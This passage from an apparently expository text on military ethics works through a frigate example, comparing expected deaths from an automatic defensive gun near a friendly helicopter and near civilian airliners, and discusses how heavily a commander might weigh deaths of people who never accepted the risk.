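These reasons lead to different conclusions in two versions of the frigate example. In one, the gun might shoot down a friendly helicopter with ten people aboard. In the other, there are no helicopters, but airliners carrying 200 people each descend across the strait to a coastal airport. Suppose an attack is likely, *E* is 4.5, including the effect on deterrence, and shooting down an airliner would have a 2 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 20,000 people.

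| | Friendly helicopter | Foreign airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of a shootdown in automatic mode | 10 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Expected deaths aboard | 1 | 1 |
| Expected deaths in a wider war | 0 | 2 |
| *S* | 1 | 3 |
| *E* | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Choice at *k* = 1 | Automatic | Automatic |

In the helicopter case, the commander has a duty to both crews, and both have accepted military risks. A *k* of 1 is therefore reasonable, or perhaps slightly higher if the distinction between doing and allowing harm still matters. The commander should choose automatic mode in either case, since only a *k* above 4.5 would change the decision. If the gun then kills the aviators, the navy owes their families an honest explanation, but reviewers would have no reason to treat the commander more harshly than one who made an equally careful choice and lost sailors.

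The airliner's passengers never accepted the risk, gain nothing from the gun, and have a right not to be killed by the navy. A commander might reasonably give each of their deaths triple weight. The weighted loss is then three for the passengers plus two for the wider war. The total of five exceeds 4.5, so the commander should keep manual control. Tripling the war deaths as well would need a separate justification, because many of the dead would be soldiers.

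No philosophical argument shows that the right weight for a passenger is three rather than two, and with a weight of two the commander should automate. Reducing the risk may be easier than settling the weight. If all the airliners land during the same two hours each day, the commander could use manual mode only for those hours. That would remove nearly all of *S* and give up about a twelfth of *E*, or 0.4 expected deaths, though the loss would be larger if the enemy learned the timetable and attacked during those hours.
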